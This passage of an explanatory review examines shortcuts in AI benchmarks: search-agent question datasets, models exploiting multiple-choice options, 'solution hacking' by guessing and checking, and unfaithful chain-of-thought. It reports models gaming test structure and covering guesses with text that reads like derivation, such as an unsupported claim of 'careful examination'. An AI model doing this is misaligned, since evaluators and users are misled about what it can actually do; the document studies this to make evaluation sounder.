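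| FORT | 60.5% | 141.0 | 46.9 | 10.7% |
| REDSearcher | 59.5% | 92.1 | 18.7 | 11.8% |
| OpenSeeker | 67.5% | 84.7 | 9.3 | 31.9% |
| DeepDive | 94.0% | 47.7 | 15.5 | 7.4% |
| InfoSeek | 97.5% | 20.6 | 5.7 | 2.1% |

The agent solved about as many FORT questions as REDSearcher questions, but the answers to the FORT questions appeared much later in the search. Some of this delay comes from how FORT makes its questions, because it revises those that take few retrieval calls.

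A difficulty filter can quickly go out of date. DeepDive's developers kept only questions that GPT-4o had failed four times, but a newer agent solved 94% of them.

InfoSeek, not FORT, has the lowest share of answers named early, possibly because the agent finds InfoSeek's answers so soon that it has little time to guess.

### Training on questions without cheap routes

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model to reproduce good examples. For a search agent, these are usually trajectories, which are complete records of a stronger model's reasoning, searches and results. If the answer appears in round 2 of a 50-call trajectory, most of the example may show how to check an answer rather than how to find one.

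Deng and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 40,000 successful trajectories that DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced on FORT questions. They tested it on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 human-written questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The model's score rose from 62.9 to 83.3, close to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 84.4. The increase doesn't show how much the absence of shorter paths in FORT questions contributed, since 40,000 trajectories on other questions might also have helped a lot.

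A smaller, more direct experiment compared four training sets of 3,000 trajectories each, three from a pool of six open datasets and one from FORT. The researchers used the same stronger model, base model and training method for all four.

| Training questions | Retrieval calls | Round in which the answer appears | Model names the answer before finding it | BrowseComp score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
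| Pooled open datasets | 30 | 4.3 | 8.7% | 55.7 |
| Pooled open datasets | 65 | 7.6 | 13.4% | 59.7 |
| Pooled open datasets | 100 | 10.7 | 16.1% | 60.7 |
| FORT | 100 | 18.9 | 9.2% | 63.9 |

Longer searches helped even when they came from the pooled datasets. At the same average length, FORT added another 3.2 points, a modest difference given that the researchers ran the test only once per model. If the two scores came from independent samples of 1,266 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points. The sampling uncertainty may be smaller because both models answered the same questions, but two training runs can also differ by chance.

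FORT questions also differ from the others in topic, source and style, not only in their shortcuts. Like BrowseComp questions, they use several vague clues, so a model might improve on BrowseComp partly because it has practised on questions with similar wording.

In another experiment, the researchers removed six of FORT's controls one after another. The share of questions that the search agent solved rose from 64.2% to 92.0%, while its average number of retrieval calls fell from 92.3 to 30.7. They also trained a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model on data from three of these stages. It scored 61.9 when trained on data made with all six controls, 58.1 without the first three and 54.9 without any.

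A seven-point drop is harder to attribute to chance. But the trajectories also got much shorter as the controls were removed, which could explain much of the loss. In the experiment with pooled datasets, going from 100 calls to 30 lowered performance by five points, though the training setup was different, so the two drops aren't directly comparable.

Deng and colleagues also removed three of the controls separately, because removing several in sequence doesn't show what each one contributes. Without vague values, the agent solved 78.8% of the questions, and the answer appeared in round 9.3 instead of 16.1. Starting from better-known entities raised the share solved to 72.0%, and leaving out combined facts raised it to 67.3%. The team didn't train new models on these versions, so each control's separate effect on training remains unknown.

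All of these results concern supervised fine-tuning, where a model copies trajectories that someone has already selected. They don't establish what happens in reinforcement learning, where a model tries its own routes and gets a reward for the final answer. A dataset can still be useful when its questions have shortcuts. *OpenSeeker* reports state-of-the-art results after a single round of supervised fine-tuning on its own examples, although their answers tend to appear early.

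### Questions that contain no hints

FORT makes the clues in a question less revealing. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) instead presents WebDetective, a test whose questions contain no clues about the route to the answer.

The paper distinguishes two ways that questions give hints. Some questions tell the agent which links to follow, such as "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" Others describe the answer, so the agent can look for someone who fits, such as a question about a former footballer who presents a radio show and is at least 20 years older than his wife. Most BrowseComp and FORT questions are of this second kind. WebDetective gives neither kind of hint and just asks, "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?"

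One search of the open web would probably reveal that Kane's father is Graham Cornes, so WebDetective runs in a controlled copy of Wikipedia. Its developers start from a question whose subject and answer are directly linked, remove the link, and look for the shortest remaining path. They then hide names so that an agent can discover each entity on the path only from the page of the entity before it. To find Kane's father, the agent has to go through Kane's brother and the brother's stepmother.

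The developers kept a question only if a strong language model failed to answer it without the evidence, succeeded with all of the evidence, and failed again when any one piece was missing. The last condition rules out unnecessary steps, at least for that model. After human checks, 200 questions remained.

The evidence doesn't always prove the answer. For example, the husband of Kane's brother's stepmother is normally the brother's father, but he may not be Kane's father, since Kane and his brother could be half-brothers. A model has to make a reasonable assumption to answer.

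WebDetective accepts valid alternatives to the intended path. One question asks which compilation album contains the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The intended path goes through a single that includes the song, but an agent can also find the album on the band's discography page. The test also credits agents that combine a partial search with facts they remember.

OpenAI's o3-Pro did best of the 25 models tested, answering 56.0% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 had found or already knew enough to answer 79% of the questions, but answered only 50.5% correctly. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

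This control makes the search setting less realistic. On the live web, a developer can't hide names and can't choose the distractor passages as MuSiQue did. Developers who train agents on live search therefore have to prevent shortcuts mainly through how they build and word the questions.

### Other ways to close cheap routes

*Iris* (2026) describes a system that rewrites every entity except the answer as a description. The description must leave out the entity's name and aliases but still identify it uniquely. The system keeps a question if a reference model fails to answer it from memory but succeeds when given the supporting facts. Replacing names with descriptions prevents an agent from searching for a name in the question, but a description that fits only one entity can itself be a distinctive clue. For example, one search for "the physicist and chemist who won Nobel Prizes in two sciences"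 is enough to identify Marie Curie.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a pipeline that tries to avoid this. It finds all entities that satisfy the last relation in a question. If there are several, it adds attributes that together single out the intended answer, but each attribute must fit many other entities. It refers to every intermediate entity by its relation to the one before, so that an agent has to find them in order. In the notation above, these steps are meant to keep *d*(*P*) high.

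The pipeline discards a question if a strong model answers it from memory in any of eight attempts. An agent with search must then succeed at least once in eight attempts, but not too often in the first four. These checks show that the question is solvable and not too easy for that agent, but not which route the agent took to the answer.

*SearchArt* (2026) combines similar checks with a preference for obscure entities and for facts from many sources. It measures how widely the facts are spread by dividing the standard deviation of the number of facts per source by the mean. The paper treats a higher value as a wider spread, but under the printed formula a higher value means the facts are more concentrated. If three sources supply five facts each, the value is 0. If one supplies 13 and the others one each, so that a single page covers nearly everything, it is about 1.1. Ranking questions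 by the printed formula would therefore favour evidence co-coverage, unless lower values are ranked first.

*VistaHop* (2026), which introduces search questions about images, has the most direct test for unnecessary clues. It removes one clue at a time and reruns an agent with the same search budget. A clue counts as unnecessary if the agent still finds the answer.

In principle, this also checks every smaller set of clues. Adding a clue can only rule out candidates, so if a smaller set identifies the answer, the answer is still identified when a clue outside that set is removed. In the hotel question, the slogan alone identifies Statler, so the question can still be answered without *c₁*. Three removals are therefore enough to detect any smaller set that identifies the answer. In practice, the agent may fail to find an answer that the remaining clues identify. The test also misses questions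 that need every clue but have a single page covering them all.

### The cost of vague clues

Vague clues can make a question ambiguous. Suppose the hotel question omitted the slogan and had "an American hotelier" in place of "a hotelier from New Mexico". Statler would still fit, but so would Eugene Eppley, whose hotels Sheraton bought in 1956. A good question needs many candidates that fit each clue but only one that fits all the clues, and making any clue vaguer can increase both numbers.

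Deng and colleagues had three annotators check 150 FORT questions for this problem: 50 from drafts that FORT had accepted unchanged, 50 from drafts that were too easy, and 50 from drafts that the search agent had failed to solve. They checked the last two groups both before and after revision.

| Questions | Correct answer | Supported by the sources | Only one answer | Unambiguous wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
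| Accepted unchanged | 96% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Too easy, before revision | 98% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Too easy, after revision | 94% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Unsolved, before revision | 88% | 86% | 72% | 74% |
| Unsolved, after revision | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% |

Making the easy questions harder reduced every measure slightly. Each group had 50 questions, and three fewer were worded unambiguously after the change. The unsolved drafts were much worse to begin with, as 14 of the 50 had more than one possible answer. So when an agent fails on a question with vague clues, the cause may be a flaw in the question. One draft described a politician through "a certain European capital", "a certain year" and "a region", and an unrelated person also fitted the whole description. The revision changed these to the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe, the middle of the twentieth century and a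 federated state.

The audit covers only successful revisions. FORT's single round of revision produced a correct solution for 40% of the unsolved drafts, and the other 60% probably include many more faulty questions. Faulty questions do little harm in supervised fine-tuning, because the developers train only on trajectories that reach the expected answer, but in a test, an agent that finds a different valid answer is marked wrong.

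Checking that a question has only one answer is difficult even with a database. For *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 544 questions from relations with many candidates and used a graph of more than 7 million Wikipedia entities to verify that each had one answer. The best model answered only 34.74% correctly, while the strongest models at the time scored above 90% on BrowseComp. But the graph can rule out only the alternatives it contains, so a question could still have a second answer if the graph lacks a relevant fact. People also checked the questions, which reduces this risk.

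Agents rarely point out the problem themselves. In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave ten models multi-step questions that lacked necessary details. With search on and reasoning modes off, the models correctly identified what was missing in only 1.2% to 11.6% of cases. The test included only 86 such questions, but the result suggests that agents usually pick one reading of an ambiguous question and answer that.

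Vague clues also make an agent practise on unnatural questions. Few people looking for someone would describe them as having a first name that is a palindrome. *SearchArt* warns that an agent trained only on questions packed with clues may adapt too closely to that style, and therefore adds conversational questions modelled on real requests. One example is whether to replace two 27-inch monitors with a single 32-inch one, which takes a lot of searching to answer even though nothing in the question is hidden.

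## Working backwards from answer options or a guessed answer

A multiple-choice question already contains its answer, so a model can start from the options and work backwards. Suppose a question asks which positive number *x* satisfies *x*³ + *x* = 222 and offers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The question may be intended to test whether the model can solve a cubic equation, but a model that can't do this can still substitute each option until it finds that 6 works, since 216 + 6 = 222. It can also rule out 4 and 5, whose cubes are only 64 and 125, and guess between 6 and 7 with a 50% chance of being right.

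The wording of the options can reveal the answer too. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about what to put in a recycling bin, where the options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model that never sees the question might still pick the can, because soda is the only drink listed.

### Options before, after or without the reasoning

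Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from the options. They tested 27 models on 15 sets of questions and varied what each model saw:

- the question alone, which the model answered in its own words
- the question and the options together, before the model reasoned
- the question first, and the options only after the model had reasoned
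- the options alone

They also ran versions in which "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

Options raise scores even without any clever use of them, because a model that doesn't know the answer can guess. If a model's accuracy is *A*_FT in free text and each question has *k* options, knowledge and blind guessing together should give *A*_FT + (1 − *A*_FT)/*k*. Raman and colleagues define exploitation as the accuracy beyond that, where *A*_MC is the accuracy with options:

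*E* = *A*_MC − [*A*_FT + (1 − *A*_FT)/*k*].

For example, a model that scores 50% in free text should get 62.5% on four-option questions by guessing whenever it doesn't know. If it scores 85% on those questions, *E* is 22.5 percentage points.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they saw none, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. Nearly every model did better than it would have by guessing at random whenever it didn't know the answer. An innocent explanation, that the model made a small slip and then picked the option nearest its answer, accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

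A model with a high free-text score has less to gain from exploiting the options. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.34% without options, so knowledge and guessing alone would give it 83% on four-option questions, and *E* could be at most 17 points. Some of the measured gaps may also come from the marking, because the program that compared free-text answers with the expected ones could reject a right answer in an unexpected form.

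The timing of the options mattered a great deal. When models reasoned without the options and then had to choose a letter immediately, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance. Most reasoning models can't answer without reasoning again, but the researchers could turn reasoning off in the Qwen3 models when they chose a letter. Even after subtracting what each model could score from the options alone, all but one of the Qwen3 and ordinary models did better when they could reason about the question and the options together.

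### What a model can do with the options alone

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested language models on multiple-choice questions while showing them only the answer options. Every reasoning model beat every ordinary model, and the best, Qwen3 32B, scored 13 points above random guessing. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, without seeing any of the questions.

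The models may have achieved these scores without relying on superficial cues. Balepur and colleagues read the reasoning of three models on 180 option-only attempts at ARC. The models sometimes used superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but they also recalled relevant facts, rejected false statements and tried to work out the missing question. When they guessed at the question, their guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if they got the answer right and 9% if they got it wrong. Superficial cues were more common in the reasoning behind wrong answers.

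An option-only score therefore overstates how many questions have a superficial cue. It also can't show how a model behaves when it has the question, for the same reason that a hypothesis-only classifier can't show how a full model handles natural language inference. The models' written reasoning may not match how they chose their answers, although it passed three checks. In one, the models mentioned cues that the researchers had planted in the options.

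Editing the options can confirm that a cue mattered. In one ARC question about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the bottle.

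### Why harder wrong options do not reliably help

An obvious repair is to write more and better wrong options. MMLU-Pro does this for MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. It has up to ten options per question instead of four, and it leaves out questions that most models found easy. Raman and colleagues compared option-only scores on the two tests, rescaled so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1:

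(*k* × accuracy − 1) / (*k* − 1).

MMLU-Pro's answer options were less informative than MMLU's for most models, but ordinary models still scored around 0.05 to 0.10 on MMLU-Pro. Two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than ordinary models did from MMLU's.

A wrong option makes the answer harder to guess only if it is plausible, and the more options a question has, the more likely it is that at least one is implausible. *BenchMarker* reports that MMLU-Pro's machine-written options lowered accuracy but also introduced faulty wrong options and questions with several right answers. The lower scores on MMLU-Pro are therefore partly due to bad questions.

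Answer options can also mislead developers who want to learn from a model's errors. The 2026 version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, by Raman and colleagues, adds that the wrong option a model picks often misrepresents the mistake it made.

### Replacing the right option

Another fix, used in *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025), is to replace the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. The model has to reject every other option, because it can no longer recognise the right answer by its association with the question.

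They tried this on MMLU and on a private set of Spanish university entrance questions, with professional translations of both. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private set. The table shows some of the English MMLU results.

| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
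| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models rely on memory more than reasoning. One problem with this interpretation is that GPT-3.5 Turbo, in the bottom row, scored 9%, while guessing would give about 25%, which means that it avoided the new option. Exam writers often include "none of the above" as a wrong answer, and a model may have learned not to choose it. Rejecting three wrong options can also take more knowledge than recognising the right one, so even a model that reasons well could lose accuracy.

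The opposite habit, favoring "none of the above", would inflate a model's score when that option replaces the right answer in every question. A model that always picked it would score 100%. Raman and colleagues avoided this by making "none of the above" correct in only one of every *k* questions. When they hid the question, reasoning models picked it 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time, apparently because they treated the setup as a possible trick. With the question visible, DeepSeek-R1-70B wrongly picked it in only 6% of cases, but also missed it in 42% of the cases where it was right. A preference for that option therefore probably doesn't fully explain the model's small drop on MMLU.

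Replacing the right option can also produce bad questions. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced it in 100 medical exam questions and kept only the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. On those, six models using step-by-step reasoning lost between 8.8 (DeepSeek-R1) and 38.2 (Llama 3.3 70B) percentage points of accuracy. So accuracy fell even when the questions had been checked and the models wrote out their reasoning, though with 68 questions the margins of error are wide.

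Newer models seem to do better. In a summary of their later work, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) report much smaller losses for recent models trained to reason. They also report that a model's size didn't reliably predict its loss.

### Guessed answers to open-ended science problems

Removing the options doesn't stop a model from working backwards, because it can supply its own candidates. Given *x*³ + *x* = 222 without options, it can try 4, 5 and 6 and stop when one fits. Ren and colleagues studied this in mathematics, physics and chemistry under the name solution hacking. They count a correct solution as hacked if it meets three conditions:

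1. The shortcut replaces an essential step that the problem was meant to test. Guessing an incidental value doesn't count.
2. It replaces the skill in question instead of using it in a different way. An unusual but legitimate method doesn't count.
3. The reasoning doesn't independently establish the answer. It shows only that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

They sort the shortcuts into five kinds, with a sixth category for the rest.

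| Kind | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Tries values where the problem calls for a derivation | Testing numbers near 200,162 to find six primes |
| Enumeration | Goes through candidates without showing that the list is complete | Stopping at the first whole number that fits |
| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases | Guessing a formula with the golden ratio from 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 |
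| Formula guessing | Recalls or supposes a formula instead of deriving it | Remembering that a certain elastic rope hangs in a parabola |
| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer and checks only that it fits | Recalling salts until one has the right metal content |
| Other | Asserts the decisive result or solves an easier problem | Dropping one of the stated constraints |

Formula guessing made up 66% of the shortcuts in physics, and answer guessing made up 60% of those in chemistry. Searching and pattern guessing were mostly confined to mathematics, where a model can often check a candidate with little computation. These shares are rough, because an expert and an early version of the automatic judge agreed on the kind of shortcut in fewer than half of the 67 solutions they both flagged.

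The six-primes problem is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number *N*. The model reasoned that each prime must be close to the sixth root of *N*, about 200,162.3. It then tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality and multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until the product matched *N*. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model used a local search instead of the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

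However, the search in this example is a valid substitute under the definition used here, not a shortcut, because it proves its result. Every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, so six primes that multiply to *N* are the only possible answer. The search also doesn't seem to meet Ren and colleagues' own third condition.

Two models each tested a candidate answer to a chemistry problem, but only the first had grounds for rejecting the alternatives. It had to identify a metal salt. It derived an equation linking the masses of the metal and the rest of the compound, then tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to rule out alternatives. The second model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed the 81% and stopped, without calculating the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%).

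### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

Ren and colleagues had eleven models produce 3,528 solutions to contest problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions written by experts. Three language models, which did not see the correct answers, then voted on whether each solution used a shortcut. No model judged its own solutions.

Derivation-adjusted accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without a flagged shortcut. If *A* is ordinary accuracy and *h* is the share of correct answers that the judge flagged, it equals

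*A* × (1 − *h*).

GPT-5.5, for example, answered 48.1% of the questions correctly, and the judge flagged 21.0% of those correct answers for using a shortcut. Its derivation-adjusted accuracy, which counts only the correct answers that were not flagged, is 0.481 × 0.79 = 38.0%.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
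| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Across the eleven models, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%. GPT-5.5 ranked first on ordinary accuracy but third after the adjustment, behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Weaker models took shortcuts more often when they couldn't solve a problem properly, but their shortcuts led to correct solutions less often. The judge flagged 60% of GPT-4.1's solutions, and only about 7% of those were correct. Claude Opus 4.7's flagged solutions were correct about as often as its unflagged ones.

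### Harder problems and newer versions

The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% to contest problems and 37.4% to HLE questions. These rates include wrong answers, even though the definition of solution hacking requires a correct one, so they don't measure how far shortcuts inflate scores. The three rates also cover different sets of models, because only strong models were given the easy problems. With only the strongest version from each model family, the rates still rose steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%.

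Difficulty isn't the only factor. PHYBench's physics problems are among the hardest in the set, yet the judge flagged only 16% of their solutions, compared with 42% for HLE's mathematics questions. This may be because PHYBench's answers are often formulas, which are harder to find by trial and error than whole numbers, though Ren and colleagues treat this explanation as only suggestive.

Shortcuts mostly became less common in newer versions of a model. The rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8, which was also less accurate. A single judge from outside each family assessed its models, and some judges are much stricter than others, so the rates are comparable only within a family.

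### Telling models not to guess

Ren and colleagues also tested whether models could derive the answers they had been guessing. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro four instructions against shortcuts. Each instruction allowed the model to say that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
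| None | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Derive the answer, but search exhaustively if the problem calls for it | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Avoid a list of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Prove that no other answer is possible | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Name the method first, then mark every guessed step | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

The strictest instruction cut accuracy by 8.2 points (from 41.5% to 33.3%) but derivation-adjusted accuracy by only 3.4 (from 34.7% to 31.3%). The paper's introduction gives a larger drop in accuracy, from 50.6% to 37.3%, for a set of hard mathematics problems. Ren and colleagues argue that if the models could have derived the answers they guessed, blocking the guesses would have raised derivation-adjusted accuracy. Instead, the models mostly declined to answer.

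That argument fits the hardest problems best. On contest mathematics, instructing models to prove the answer raised their derivation-adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, so they had sometimes guessed answers they could have derived.

The strictest instruction also removed answers that the judge would have accepted. These made up 3.4 of the 8.2 points it removed, or about 40%. The mildest instruction removed fewer flagged answers but didn't reduce the accepted ones. A model may also respond to such an instruction by presenting a guess as a derivation. The judge is prone to miss this, since many of its errors were recalled answers followed by text that read like analysis. Some of the fall in flagged solutions could therefore come from guesses that the judge failed to detect.

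### Are the reported rates lower bounds?

Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the judge misses more shortcuts than it falsely reports. To check the judge, they had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The judge caught 61% of the shortcuts that the experts confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they considered sound. It agreed with the experts 75% of the time, which is modest given that a judge that called every solution sound would have agreed about 65% of the time.

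Whether such a judge reports too many shortcuts or too few depends on how common they are. If the true rate is *t* and these error rates hold, the reported rate is

0.61*t* + 0.17(1 − *t*).

The judge's estimate is lower than the true rate *t* only when *t* is above 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.39), or about 30%. If the true rate is 40%, the estimate is about 35%. If the true rate is 10%, the estimate is about 21%, more than double. The experts found shortcuts in 35% of the labelled solutions, just above the 30% or so at which the two kinds of error cancel out, but that percentage doesn't apply to ordinary samples because the researchers deliberately included many solutions that an earlier judge had flagged.

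However, the judge's error rates can't be the same on every set of solutions. With a 17% rate of false alarms, it would flag at least 17% of any large set, even one with no shortcuts. It flagged only 2.2% of solutions on the easy problems, and on the hard ones it flagged 12.3% of Kimi-K3's and 14.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. So the calculation doesn't prove that the low rates are too high, and the labelled sample doesn't prove that they are too low.

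An appendix to the paper has better evidence for an undercount. It uses an earlier judge and asks how often the experts found shortcuts among flagged and unflagged solutions separately, which avoids the problem of the selected sample. In physics, the judge had flagged about 13% of the solutions from three strong models. Experts confirmed 54% of the flagged solutions in the sample and found shortcuts in 17% of the unflagged ones. The corrected rate is roughly

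0.54 × 13% + 0.17 × 87% ≈ 22%.

The same method raises the estimate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from 21% to about 38% in chemistry. The chemistry figure is the least certain because the earlier judge agreed with the experts in that subject only slightly more often than chance.

The judge therefore probably undercounts shortcuts by these three models on hard problems. This doesn't mean every figure is a lower bound, because the error rates may differ for the other eight models. The error rates also cover right and wrong answers together, while derivation-adjusted accuracy depends only on how often the judge errs on right answers.

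### Illogical steps in correct solutions

A solution can contain a mistake without using a shortcut, or use a shortcut without containing a mistake. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier study of 455 problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's o1 got the final answer right, its whole solution was right only 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for three other models. Some of those flawed solutions may have contained an algebra error but no shortcut. Ren and colleagues found that a program that checks for faulty steps detects shortcuts poorly. It passed 14.7% of the shortcut solutions they gave it and found fault with 53.0% of the sound ones.

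Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, searched solutions with correct answers for plainly illogical steps that the answer depended on and that the model never flagged as flawed. The problems came from the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. They excluded problems with easily guessed answers, such as yes or no, leaving 215.

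One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation

2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ*

has a solution in positive whole numbers. The answer is only *n* = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1, then tried *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 for *n* = 2, which didn't work. It then announced that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The solution contains no such examination. One failed attempt doesn't even rule out *n* = 2.

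A language model flagged suspicious steps, and a researcher reviewed every flagged response and confirmed illogical steps in 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 69 correct solutions (19%). With extended reasoning turned on, the same model had them in 5 of 114. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model V3 had them in 3 of 79, and its reasoning model R1 in 2 of 172. A newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged many more solutions, including 24 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 69 without extended reasoning and 26 of its 114 with it. The exact rates depend heavily on the judge, but the reasoning models had lower rates under both judges.

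Leaked answers don't seem to explain the result. The equation above comes from the December 2024 exam, which took place after the models' stated training cutoffs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illogical jumps on that exam too.

The jumps also didn't reliably lead to the right answer. Arcuschin and colleagues had Claude solve each of the 13 affected problems twice more. Of the 26 new attempts, 17 contained an illogical step, and only five of those were correct, compared with eight of the nine without one. The main experiment included only correct solutions, so it counted only the jumps that happened to succeed.

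The researchers also suggest that Claude knew its steps were illogical, because in a separate conversation it flagged a step in all 13 solutions. But it also flagged steps in 40 of the other 56, so this is weak evidence that it had recognised the real errors.

### Is guessing and checking a legitimate skill?

One objection is that all of this penalises good problem-solving. Mathematicians try small cases before they know what to prove, and a chemist who recognises a compound saves a lot of work. Choosing what to try also takes knowledge, as when the model found the six primes by searching in the right place and testing the results properly. Balepur and colleagues similarly argue that eliminating false options and inferring the missing question in multiple-choice tests draw on skills that the tests are often meant to measure.

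For Ren and colleagues, whether a solution counts as a shortcut depends on what the question is for. An early version of their judge flagged 75.5% of solutions to HLE questions that mainly test knowledge. That figure is meaningless as a shortcut rate, because those questions are meant to be answered by recall. Ren and colleagues also exempt the elimination of explicit answer options, which Raman and colleagues count as exploitation. Elimination is a fair way to answer a multiple-choice exam, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the model would do without options.

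Asking whether the check settles the answer resolves much of the disagreement. Multiplying six primes settles it, so it makes little difference how the model found them. Confirming the metal content of one thallium salt settles it only if the model also rules out the others.

Recalled formulas are harder to classify. In the physics example, a model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. It got stuck, recalled that the shape is a parabola, and added a two-line justification. For an engineer who only needs the shape, reliable recall is as good as a derivation. But if the question is meant to test whether the model can derive the shape from the law of elasticity, the recalled parabola is almost no evidence that it can. A rope with a nonzero natural length hangs in a different curve, so a model that can only recall the parabola would get it wrong.

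Often nobody has written down what a question was meant to test. The experts who labelled Ren and colleagues' solutions had to infer it, and they marked some cases as borderline. A test's author could settle many such cases in advance by stating whether search and recall are allowed.

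## How to tell whether a model took the shortcut

A correct answer doesn't show which method a model used, even when the question's author has said which methods are allowed. To find out, researchers remove part of the input, change the question, or make the model answer before it has finished reasoning.

### What a partial-input score can prove

Suppose a model answers 80% of a test's questions correctly with the full input and 50% with a necessary part missing. It is tempting to conclude that shortcuts earned 50 of the 80 points. But the model may not have got the same questions right each time. If *b* is the share it got right both times, then

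80% + 50% − 100% ≤ *b* ≤ 50%,

so *b* is between 30% and 50%.

A developer who keeps the individual answers can count *b* exactly. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of language models that judge where an agent's run went wrong, splits this kind of difference into gains and losses. Here, gains are questions the model got right only with the full input, and losses are questions it got right only with the partial input. The 30-point difference could be 30 points of gains and no losses, or 50 points of gains and 20 of losses.

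Even an exact count, like the one from the split-evidence test on HotpotQA, shows at most that shortcuts were available, not that the model took them. Some of the correct answers from partial input will also be lucky guesses. On four-option questions, a model can score 50% by working out a third of the answers and guessing the rest.

A low partial-input score doesn't prove that a test is free of shortcuts either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. For example, A in the premise and B in the hypothesis meant that the premise supported the hypothesis, while A and F meant that it contradicted it. Each code word appeared equally often with every label, so neither code word alone predicted the label. A model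 given both sentences could predict every label from the two code words.

The real dataset contains a milder version of this. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to about 15% of the questions the first classifier missed. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". The correct label was contradiction, and in similar training examples, the children near cameras were mostly smiling. A hypothesis-only test can't detect this shortcut because the shortcut uses a word from each sentence. The 50% in the opening example is therefore not an upper limit on shortcut use.

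### Changing the question

Stronger evidence comes from changing a question so that the shortcut and the intended reasoning give different answers. Replacing Scarlett Johansson with Fernando Torres does this in the Olympics question. If the model then answers Spain, it probably relied on his nationality, but if it answers France, it has made some other mistake. A study that reports only the drop in accuracy doesn't distinguish between these mistakes.

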